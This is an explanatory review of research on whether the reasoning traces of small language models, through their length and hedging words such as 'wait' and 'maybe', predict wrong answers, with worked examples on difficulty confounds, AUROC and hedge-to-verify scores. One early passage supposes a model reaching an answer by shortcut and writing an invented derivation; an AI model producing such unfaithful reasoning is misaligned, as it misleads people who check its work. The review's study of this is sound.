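# Does the visible reasoning of small language models track their errors, and what does self-doubt in it show about uncertainty?

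## What does it mean for visible reasoning to track errors?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Anyone can read the trace in models with openly available weights, and it tends to contain many second thoughts, such as "wait", "maybe" and "I'm not sure this is right". Small reasoning models have up to about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), few enough to run on a laptop and sometimes a phone. They make many mistakes, so it would be useful to know whether the second thoughts are a warning. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a warning and what counts as a mistake.

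### How small models learn to write traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one of the best-known recipes. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a model of 671 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, code and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between "think" tags, which separate the trace from the answer. Training then made attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. An attempt with score r gets the advantage (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores of all 16 attempts at that problem.

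Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The score did not depend on what the trace contained. This kind of training can preserve a habit of writing "wait" if it helps on average, but it gives no extra reward for writing it only when something has gone wrong.

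Most small models learn to produce reasoning traces by imitating larger models, a process called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing small models on 800,000 samples generated by its large R1 model, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The resulting models include R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, two of the standard subjects of research on small models. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in two phases, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The models first learned from text that larger models had written. They then wrote their own responses, while training moved their probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) toward those of a larger model. So a small model has usually learned to write "wait" from a much larger one, and the word might have lost whatever connection to uncertainty it had in the larger model.

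Small models still usually learn their visible reasoning by imitation, but some now learn it through direct reinforcement learning, with mixed results. DeepSeek-AI reports that early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME and led to repetitive output. A separate run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of that model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to reason and search with no distillation step in the training loop.

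Qwen3 remained a common research subject well into 2026. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses its 1.7B and 4B versions. Its successor, Qwen3.5, has small versions with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, all of them very wordy. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) counted 230 to 390 million output tokens for each on its standard set of tests, compared with 86 million for the 397-billion-parameter flagship. Alibaba released the first open Qwen4 model on December 4, 2026. At 35 billion parameters, it is not a small model, but 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that Alibaba had promised small and medium versions.

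### What a trace looks like

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read the traces of the full-size R1 and found a regular structure. The model restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim answer, then goes over the problem again, often several times, with "wait" or "alternatively" marking the transitions. Many of the later passes return to ideas the trace has already covered, a pattern they call rumination. They found a similar process in Qwen3 but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so only some families of reasoning models share this style.

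Suppose a model is told to answer this multiple-choice question with one letter: How many packs of 6 pens must a teacher buy to have 40 pens? The options are A (6), B (7) and C (8).

> The teacher needs 40 pens and a pack has 6. 40 / 6 is about 6.67, so 6 packs, option A. Wait, 6 packs is only 36 pens. That's not enough. So round up to 7. Alternatively, maybe they want the number of packs that get used up completely? Hmm, I'm not sure. It says "must buy", so no. 7 × 6 = 42, which covers 40. Maybe I'm misreading the pack size... no, it's 6. So 7 packs, option B.

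After the closing tag, the model outputs "B". The trace contains several doubt markers, words or phrases that express hesitation ("wait", "maybe", "I'm not sure"). It also contains one self-correction, a passage that revises an earlier step, in which the model changes 6 packs to 7, but the remaining hesitation doesn't change anything.

Some models express such hesitation more often than others, for reasons that have little to do with any one question. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B writes longer responses than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and uses more words of uncertainty in them. The same number of "maybes" is therefore not equal evidence of uncertainty in different models.

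### Prediction, calibration and faithfulness

People who say that a trace "shows" a model's uncertainty may mean any of three things.

The claim that visible reasoning tracks errors may mean that the trace predicts them. Some measurable feature, such as the trace's length or its number of doubt markers, tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. This is a statistical claim about many traces, and it can be true even if the words in them mean nothing.

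Saying that visible reasoning tracks errors may mean that the reasoning trace expresses calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The confidence might be implicit in the wording of the trace, or it might be stated as a probability or phrase when someone asks the model how sure it is.

Or they may mean that the trace is faithful, which means that the written reasoning describes what actually determined the answer. A model could reach option B through a shortcut and then generate a plausible derivation of B, and that trace would be unfaithful.

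Each of these can hold without the others, though they are easy to confuse. A model might pick its answers by shortcut and end every trace with "I'm certain", but write "wait" twice as often before wrong answers as before right ones. Its traces would predict errors, even though the stated confidence is uninformative and the derivations don't show how it chose its answers. Another model might be right 60% of the time and attach "60% sure" to every answer, again with an invented derivation. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help a reader find the wrong 40%. A third model could divide 40 by 6, round down, write exactly that, and answer "A, definitely", in the same tone it uses for everything. Its trace would be faithful, so a reader who checked the arithmetic could catch the mistake, but no hesitation in the text would point to it.

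Real models show something like this separation. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two larger gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace at ten points and made the model answer at each cut. Accuracy rose as the models received more of their own traces, so the traces helped. But the probability on the chosen option also rose, at similar rates for right and wrong answers. A trace can therefore improve the answer without making the model's confidence a better guide to whether that answer is right. Ballon and colleagues do not assume that a trace that helps is a faithful explanation, and tests of faithfulness need a different design.

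### Wrong, misformatted or missing

"Error" can also mean several things. A model can give a wrong answer. It can also reach the right answer but give it in the wrong form, such as "7 packs" when the instructions require a letter. This is a failure of format compliance, which means giving the answer in the required form, such as one option letter, a boxed number or valid JSON (a structured format that other software can read). Or the model can hit its token limit, the cap on how much text it may produce, while still reasoning, and give no answer.

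An automatic grader may score all of these as zero. In the experiment by Ballon and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped over the last tenth of the trace and finished below that of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Formatting caused the drop, though someone looking only at the accuracy curve would blame the final stretch of reasoning. In 27% of its traces, the model had produced the "boxed" notation usual in mathematics. The test then read off a single letter as the answer, and the notation biased that letter toward option A.

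Running out of tokens during reasoning is most familiar to people who run models on their own machines. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) found that the model used up a default limit of 8,192 tokens thinking about mundane problems. Raising the limit to 262,144 solved the problem. That model is three times the size of the largest small models, but the token counts for the small Qwen3.5 models suggest they could run out too.

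How an evaluation handles these cases can change its result. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a "thinking budget". When the trace reaches a set length, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now, so the model gives an early answer, which may be right or wrong, instead of none. Other researchers drop responses that their software cannot parse, so the accuracy they report excludes format failures. Counting cut-off traces as wrong creates a link between length and error, because traces that hit the limit are by definition among the longest.

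### How difficulty can make doubt look informative

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. Doubt markers appear in 20% of the easy traces and 80% of the hard ones, but within each difficulty level, traces with doubt are right exactly as often as traces without it.

| Questions | With doubt | Right | Without doubt | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
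| 100 hard | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

In the bottom row, doubt looks like a strong warning of error. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) define the lift of a behaviour as accuracy when it is present in the trace minus accuracy when it is absent. Here the lift of doubt is 42 − 78 = −36 percentage points. But the example is constructed so that doubt does not predict errors among questions of the same difficulty. The lift is negative because the bottom row pools both difficulty levels, and hard questions have both more doubt and more errors.

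AUROC, the other common measure, is misleading in the same way. It is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, 58 of the 80 wrong answers come with doubt, and 78 of the 120 right answers come without it. A random pair is in the correct order with probability 58/80 × 78/120, or about 0.47. The two answers tie with probability 0.43, which adds 0.22. The AUROC is therefore about 0.69, well above chance, even though the signal is useless within each difficulty level. AUROC can be computed for anything that ranks answers, including trace length, stated confidence and the output of a probe, and all of these can pick up difficulty in the same way. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether the answer will be right, from the model's internal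 activations.

Good calibration doesn't solve this problem either, because it only requires confidence to match accuracy. If the model gave 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one, it would be perfectly calibrated within each level and reach an AUROC of 0.81, but it still couldn't tell a good attempt at a given question from a bad one. AUROC measures only the ordering, so it would be the same if the model gave 99% and 95% instead, although the confidence on hard questions would then be far above the 30% accuracy.

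Lift also depends on the mix of questions. With 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones, the same model behaving the same way would show a lift of about −17 points, and with only easy questions it would show a lift of zero. Two studies can therefore report quite different lifts for doubt even if the models they tested behave the same way.

The pooled numbers are still useful. Someone with 200 answers and time to check 100 would find 58 of the 80 errors by checking the ones with doubt. But the pooled numbers can't show that doubt indicates anything about the particular attempt it appears in, or that the least hesitant of several attempts at one question is the most likely to be right. To test those claims, researchers have one model answer the same question several times and compare the traces that contain the behaviour with those that don't. This within-question comparison holds difficulty fixed.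 In the example, the difference in error rate would be zero. The method can only use questions where some traces show the behaviour and others don't. It also doesn't establish cause, because a slip early in a trace could produce both the doubt and the wrong answer.

Real small models can show a pattern similar to the invented one. Across eight text-only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and three benchmarks, Nyandwi and colleagues found a pooled lift of −13.9 points for expressions of doubt. They then sampled eight traces per question from Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems. The within-question difference was +0.6 points for the version that reasons at length, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was −9.4 points for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so some of the link remained. The within-question figures come from a single model family on one benchmark, so the gap between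 them and the pooled figure can't be attributed entirely to difficulty.

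## Are longer reasoning traces more often wrong?

Length is the easiest feature of a trace to measure, because counting tokens doesn't require deciding what counts as doubt. In small reasoning models, longer traces are more often wrong, even among several attempts at the same problem. But the link is much stronger for some questions than others, and researchers disagree about how much it depends on reasoning training.

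### Several attempts at the same problem

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B answer 30 mathematics problems from each of five benchmarks, ten times per problem. For each problem that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, they compared the average length of its wrong answers with that of its right ones. The wrong answers were longer by 5,541 tokens on average for the 1.5B model and by 5,910 for the 7B model. These gaps are large, given that the 7B model's answers in the paper's main tests averaged about 5,000 tokens on one of these benchmarks and 11,400 on the hardest.

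The comparison is between traces for the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the gap. But a few very long traces can raise an average, and traces that hit the token limit are both very long and almost always wrong. Yi and colleagues show a trace from the 1.5B model, with a 16,000-token budget, that breaks down into stray punctuation and repetitions of the word "Wait".

Another of their wrong traces is long for a more ordinary reason: the model got stuck. The problem, about two dog walkers, asks for a value of x other than zero. The 1.5B model kept deriving x = 0, and each time it started over with a new reading of the question. The length did not cause the error, and a correct derivation would have ended the trace much sooner.

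Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, examined how accuracy varies with answer length in two 1.5B models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, which is R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning. Each model answered every question in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) ten times, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per answer. The researchers sorted each set of ten answers by length, then calculated accuracy across all questions for the shortest answer, the second shortest and so on.

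Accuracy peaked among the shorter answers and then declined with length. For R1-Distill, the most accurate answer was the second shortest on MATH and the fourth shortest on GSM8K. For DeepScaleR, it was the shortest on MATH and the second shortest on GSM8K. A very short attempt can be slightly less accurate than a somewhat longer one, perhaps because it skips a necessary step, but the longest attempts are less accurate still. The shortest answer was right on more than 60% of questions for every combination of model and benchmark.

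This same-problem evidence comes from R1-Distill models and a direct descendant, all tested on mathematics. It is still stronger than the evidence from Qwen3-4B, where the link between doubt and errors almost disappeared in the within-question comparison.

### Does the length cause the errors?

Su and colleagues suspect that length itself causes some of the errors in longer traces. They argue that once a trace contains enough reasoning to reach the right answer, further text only adds chances to go wrong. If this were a major source of errors, training a model to write less should make it clearly more accurate.

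They tried such training by sampling two answers to each question and teaching the model to prefer the shorter one, whether or not it was right. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, mostly because the wrong answers got shorter, while the right ones shrank by 10% to 25%. They describe the resulting accuracy as acceptable, but we would expect a clear improvement if excess text were causing many of the mistakes.

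Yi and colleagues trained for brevity and correctness together. Their reward for an answer y is

r(y) = α · correct(y) − β · |length(y) − L|

where correct(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, α and β set the balance, and L is the length of the shortest right answer among eight attempts at the problem. If all eight are wrong, L is their average length. On mathematics, the 7B model's output shrank by 62% and its accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The 1.5B model's output shrank by more than three quarters, with a gain of 2.5 to 3.2 points depending on α.

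Those gains can't be attributed to brevity alone, because the training also rewarded correct answers and shorter traces are less likely to run out of tokens. Accuracy fell for both models on two of the three coding benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it fell from 72.0% to 62.8% for the 1.5B model and from 85.4% to 79.9% for the 7B model. Both experiments suggest that much of the text in these traces is unnecessary, at least in mathematics, and that long traces are more often a result of failure than a cause of it.

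### Comparing different questions

When a model answers each of many questions once, the length of a trace depends on the question as well as the attempt, and right and wrong answers can differ greatly in average length. Su and colleagues found that R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 2,907 tokens for right answers on MATH and 6,521 for wrong ones. The gap was much smaller on the easier GSM8K, where the same model averaged 667 tokens for right answers and 842 for wrong ones.

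They also checked whether length follows difficulty, using one model's results to rate how hard the questions were for the other. On MATH questions that DeepScaleR always got right, it averaged 1,691 tokens when R1-Distill also always got them right and 2,833 when R1-Distill sometimes missed them. Length therefore rises with difficulty among questions the model reliably answers.

Traces stop getting longer with difficulty on the hardest questions. R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH questions that it always failed but DeepScaleR sometimes solved. On questions that both models always failed, which are presumably harder, it averaged only 6,500. Su and colleagues call this underthinking. These averages are hard to interpret because many of the traces must have reached the 8,000-token cap. Still, traces varied widely in length on questions that a model never got right, so a short trace doesn't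 guarantee that the model was capable of answering correctly.

The cap probably does not explain the whole pattern. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated many 1.5B and 7B models on six mathematics benchmarks, most of them with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Answers close to the limit were almost always wrong, but among answers that finished well below it, longer ones were also more often wrong. This trend was especially clear above 10,000 tokens, and it was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained only on written examples.

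Hochlehnert and colleagues pooled benchmarks of very different difficulty. R1-Distill-1.5B scores about 85% on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, and about 22% on AIME 2025. Difficulty therefore probably accounts for part of the trend. The sampling experiments on R1-Distill rule out the effect of difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem.

### Where the longest traces are not the worst

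Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, found a model whose pattern looks quite different. They sampled three answers to each of 150 problems from MATH-500, sorted each model's 450 answers by length and divided them into ten equal groups. The table gives each group's accuracy, in percent, for two of their four models.

| Length group | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (longest) |
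|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

R1-Distill-7B's accuracy collapses in the longest fifth of its traces, but Qwen3's clearly does not. Zhai and colleagues describe the Qwen3 result as essentially flat, which slightly understates the drop in accuracy from about 97% in the shortest fifth to about 74% from the fourth of the ten length groups to the ninth. The recovery to 84% in the last group could easily be chance, as each group has only 45 answers.

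They suggest that R1-Distill writes long traces when it has difficulty with a problem, while Qwen3 writes them more by default. To support this, they took traces that led to right answers, cut them off at earlier and earlier points and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, they could remove the last 91% of Qwen3-30B's steps on average and still get the right answer, compared with 61% for R1-Distill-7B. When correct traces contain this many unneeded steps, length is less useful for identifying wrong answers.

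The token limit may also have contributed to the collapse by cutting off some traces before they reached an answer. The stated limit was 8,192 tokens for every model. R1-Distill's longest group of traces averages 4,727 words, and mathematical text of that length can easily fill 8,192 tokens. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, which is more than 8,192 tokens would normally hold, so the limit evidently did not apply to Qwen3 in the same way.

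This Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, is not small either, and the result does not seem to hold for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B on all of MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which fewer than 1% of answers reached. A random wrong answer was longer than a random right one about 87% of the time (AUROC 0.868).

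### Length compared with stated confidence

An alternative to counting tokens is to ask the model how sure it is. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, OpenThinker3-7B and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B. All six are derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The ten datasets cover medicine, science, trivia, general knowledge and predictions of people's income from census data, with 1,000 questions from each. Three prompts asked for confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as part of a list of five guesses.

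The table shows the AUROC for the 32B models with the numeric prompt, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

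Trace length predicts correctness about as well as asking the model how confident it is, and it requires no extra computation because the trace has already been generated. Devic and colleagues report similar results for the two 7B models. In the model without reasoning training, length predicts correctness only slightly better than chance, and they conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness.

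To add the two signals, they rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than average, with confidence half a standard deviation below average, gets an uncertainty score of 1.5. For the 32B models, the sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, so length and stated confidence can't measure exactly the same thing. Among answers with the same stated confidence, the longer ones were still more often wrong.

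Each model answered each question once, so these AUROCs compare different questions and could reflect only how difficult the questions were. Devic and colleagues tested this with OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 mathematics problems that another model, GPT-4o, had sorted into difficulty levels. Within each level, length still distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance. This is a weaker control than repeated attempts at one problem, because problems within a level can differ widely in difficulty and GPT-4o's ratings may not match what is hard for OpenThinker2. Length and stated confidence were both less informative on subsets where accuracy was low, and on very hard benchmarks length may not be informative at all.

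### A bias in training

The link between length and error might also be a side effect of the training algorithm. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, which acts as a penalty, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. Among right answers, the same division favors short ones. Training could therefore make a model's wrong answers longer through this division alone.

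To test this, Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH problems twice, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The average AUROC of length over the ten datasets was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO, so the link does not depend on the bias. But these gains of about three points are small next to the 9 to 14 points that separate the 32B reasoning models from Qwen2.5 in the table, and the experiment does not show what produces that larger effect. Training made the 7B model's stated confidence less informative, with its AUROC falling from 0.618 to below 0.57 under both methods.

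### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues propose a mechanism involving "forking" tokens, points where the text could easily have gone another way. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy of that distribution, −Σ p log p, is near zero when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Forking tokens are those that tend to appear where entropy is high, such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "alternatively".

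The idea is that a model with no clear way forward passes through more forks, and every fork leads to more text. Devic and colleagues counted the 50 highest-entropy tokens in each trace. Across the ten datasets, the median rank correlation between this count and trace length was well above 0.8 in both 32B reasoning models. For OpenThinker2-32B, the count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best single word for each dataset, which was "maybe" on seven of the ten, gave an average of 0.724, but this figure is inflated because the researchers picked the words after seeing the results.

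Trace length and the number of hedging expressions are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which one accounts for the link with errors. Althoubi tried to separate them in Qwen3-8B. The number of hedging expressions predicted errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi statistically removed the part of that number that length could predict, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than chance. In this model, hedging expressions seem to predict errors only because longer traces contain more of them.

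That is evidence against the words themselves having a special role, but it doesn't refute the idea of forks. If forks make a trace long, then controlling for length would also remove their effect. Testing the mechanism properly would require changing the number of forks and measuring length and accuracy. The entropy measurements also come from 32B models, so the mechanism remains a plausible guess for small models.

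### Length without reasoning training

Althoubi disputes the claim that reasoning training makes length informative. The study sampled eight answers per problem from each of eight model configurations. Four wrote reasoning traces, including the small models Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-Think-7B. Two were Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with their reasoning mode switched off, and two were Google's Gemma 3 models of 12 and 27 billion parameters, which have had no reasoning training.

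On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for the four models that reasoned and 0.878 for the four that did not. Gemma-3-27B had the highest value, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative with reasoning, and recorded that the prediction failed.

The result is solid evidence that length can predict errors without reasoning training. It is weaker evidence for small models, because neither Gemma model is small and Qwen3-8B has had reasoning training, even when its reasoning mode is off. Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher with reasoning mode on (0.868) than off (0.838).

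Althoubi attributes the difference between this result and the near-chance one for Qwen2.5 to the type of question. On competition mathematics, any model has to write out its working, and harder problems need more of it, so length varies widely. On multiple-choice and knowledge questions, an ordinary model's answers are about the same length whether they are right or wrong. Across the eight configurations, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice.

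This makes the two studies compatible, but training still matters. Devic and colleagues used the same ten datasets before and after reasoning training, so the type of question can't explain the improvement they saw. Reasoning training plausibly lets a model write at length about questions it would otherwise answer briefly, which creates variation in length where there was little before.

Multiple choice also limits any signal because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model with accuracy a knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Then K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and the best possible AUROC is

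K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

because no signal from the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Qwen3-8B gets about 63% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. This gives K ≈ 0.51 and a ceiling of about 0.90. Guessing thus explains some of the weakness of length on multiple choice, but not most of it.

Trace length can therefore predict errors much better on one benchmark than on another. When Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks, the AUROC of length fell for every model, by 0.129 for Qwen3-8B and 0.161 for Olmo-3-Think-7B, to about 0.74 for both. Two of those four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the effect of changing the subject can't be separated from the effect of changing the format. Whatever the cause, a cutoff such as "distrust anything over 8,000 tokens" needs to be set separately for each kind of task.

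### Choosing between answers by length

If wrong attempts at a problem run longer than right ones, length could help in choosing among several attempts. Su and colleagues, and also Hochlehnert and colleagues, suggest using it to aid majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting such votes, including by length, across eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. On most problems, the attempts agree too strongly for the weights to change the result. Althoubi tested only weighting, so discarding the longest answers before the vote might still help.

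Agreement among the attempts is a better signal than length. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other benchmarks. When Althoubi fitted a predictor to six signals, length had almost no weight for this model but some for Olmo-3-Think-7B. A weakness of agreement is that reasoning models' mistakes tend to coincide. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong at least twice in both modes, two wrong attempts gave the same answer 37% of the time with reasoning off and 46% with it on. That comparison covers only 21 problems, but the difference was in the same direction in all nine such comparisons across the two Qwen3 sizes and five benchmarks.

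## Do words of doubt predict a wrong answer?

Reasoning traces with more words of doubt end in wrong answers more often, in both small and large models. The strength of the link depends a lot on which words researchers count and what they compare the count with. Most studies compare traces from different questions, so their results are more useful for sorting a batch of answers than for interpreting a single "maybe".

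### Counting individual words

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, looked for words associated with errors in the reasoning traces of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models got about 70% right on 4,428 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and about 9% right on 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. For each common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's average accuracy on that benchmark.

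Averaged over the two models and two benchmarks, this ratio was 0.67 for "guess" and 0.70 for "stuck". The link was strongest for R1 on Omni-MATH, where the ratio for "guess" was 0.42. R1 solved 72.5% of those problems overall, but only about 30% of the ones where its trace contained "guess". Claude solved 69% overall and about 55% of the ones where its trace contained "guess". No word was as good a sign of a right answer as these were of a wrong one.

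The 25 words most consistently linked to errors also include "positions", "constraints", "called" and "four", which don't express doubt. They may be common in the kinds of problems that the models often get wrong. R1 solved 78% of the algebra problems but only 58% of those in discrete mathematics, where positions and constraints come up often. This could also explain some of the link between "guess" and errors.

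Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also calculated a hedging rate, the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one expression from a fixed list of hedges. It correlated only weakly with accuracy. On Omni-MATH the correlation was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam it was −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at −0.24, the hedging rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The choice of hedges may partly explain the weak correlations, because the list includes "should", "would" and "mainly", which are common in confident writing, and leaves out "guess", "stuck" and "wait".

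Certain words in the traces predicted errors on both Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, while trace length was related to accuracy only on Omni-MATH. One rule marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. This rule had a Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. A cutoff on the model's stated confidence scored below 0.09 on both. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the researchers found the five words by analyzing the same traces.

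The researchers warn that words of doubt could just be more common on harder problems. Their data fit that explanation, since the median hedging rate was about 10% of sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on the much harder exam.

### Hedges outside the trace

Hedges are also associated with errors in the shorter texts that models write for their users. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons and briefly explain each label. Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and fewer causal ones, such as "because". "But" and "however" were about equally common in explanations of right and wrong labels. These explanations are justifications of a label, not reasoning traces, and all four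 models are large.

Counting words of doubt does not distinguish a model's own uncertainty from uncertainty in what it describes. In one example from Ahtisham and colleagues, a model explained a wrong label by writing that the teacher was clarifying the idea that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". They treat this "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it belongs to the idea the teacher was discussing, which the model could have reported with complete confidence.

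Hedges in final answers predict errors poorly, mainly because they are rare. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured unprompted hedging in the answers of large language models. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56. Nearly all reasoning traces, at least in small models, contain some hedging, so the mere presence of a hedge is a poor predictor of error there too. A useful measure has to account for the number of hedges and what else the trace contains.

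### The ratio of hedges to checks

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) compares the number of hedges with the number of times the model checks its work, on the idea that a "maybe" matters less if the model then tests the claim. The method identifies which words count as hedges and which as checks separately for each model.

Pandey and colleagues started with two general word lists. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that an uncertain speaker uses (hedges) and 50 words that a speaker uses when testing an answer (checks). They kept a word if at least three of the models each included it in at least three of their five lists. An embedding model then turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The researchers used the ten words closest to the center of each group as seeds. The hedge seeds include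 "maybe", "perhaps", "probably", "likely" and "seems", and the check seeds include "check", "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".

The next step adapts the lists to one model, using 90 of its traces. Nobody has to mark these as right or wrong. The software collects every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine of the traces. It then calculates, for each phrase g,

Δ(g) = cos(g, c_check) − cos(g, c_hedge)

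where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors and c_check and c_hedge are the centers of the two groups of seeds. A phrase with a clearly positive Δ joins the list of checks, one with a clearly negative Δ joins the list of hedges, and the software discards the rest. For Qwen3-4B, the cutoffs were 0.17 for checks and −0.20 for hedges.

A trace with h hedges and v checks then gets the score

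h / (v + 1)

which Pandey and colleagues call the hedge-to-verify ratio. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. A higher ratio means more doubt, and a trace without hedges always scores 0.

Suppose a model has to say how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15.

> From 9:40 to 11:40 is 120 minutes, so it's probably 120 minus 25, which is 95. Maybe they want hours as well? No, all the options are in minutes. Let me check: 20 minutes to 10:00, 60 more to 11:00, then 15. That's 95. So perhaps option B... yes, B.

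If we count only the seed words, the reasoning contains three hedges ("probably", "maybe" and "perhaps") and one check ("check"), so the ratio is 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5. If the model had done the same second calculation without first writing "Let me check", the ratio would have been 3. Also, one of the hedges is about how to interpret the question, not whether 95 is right.

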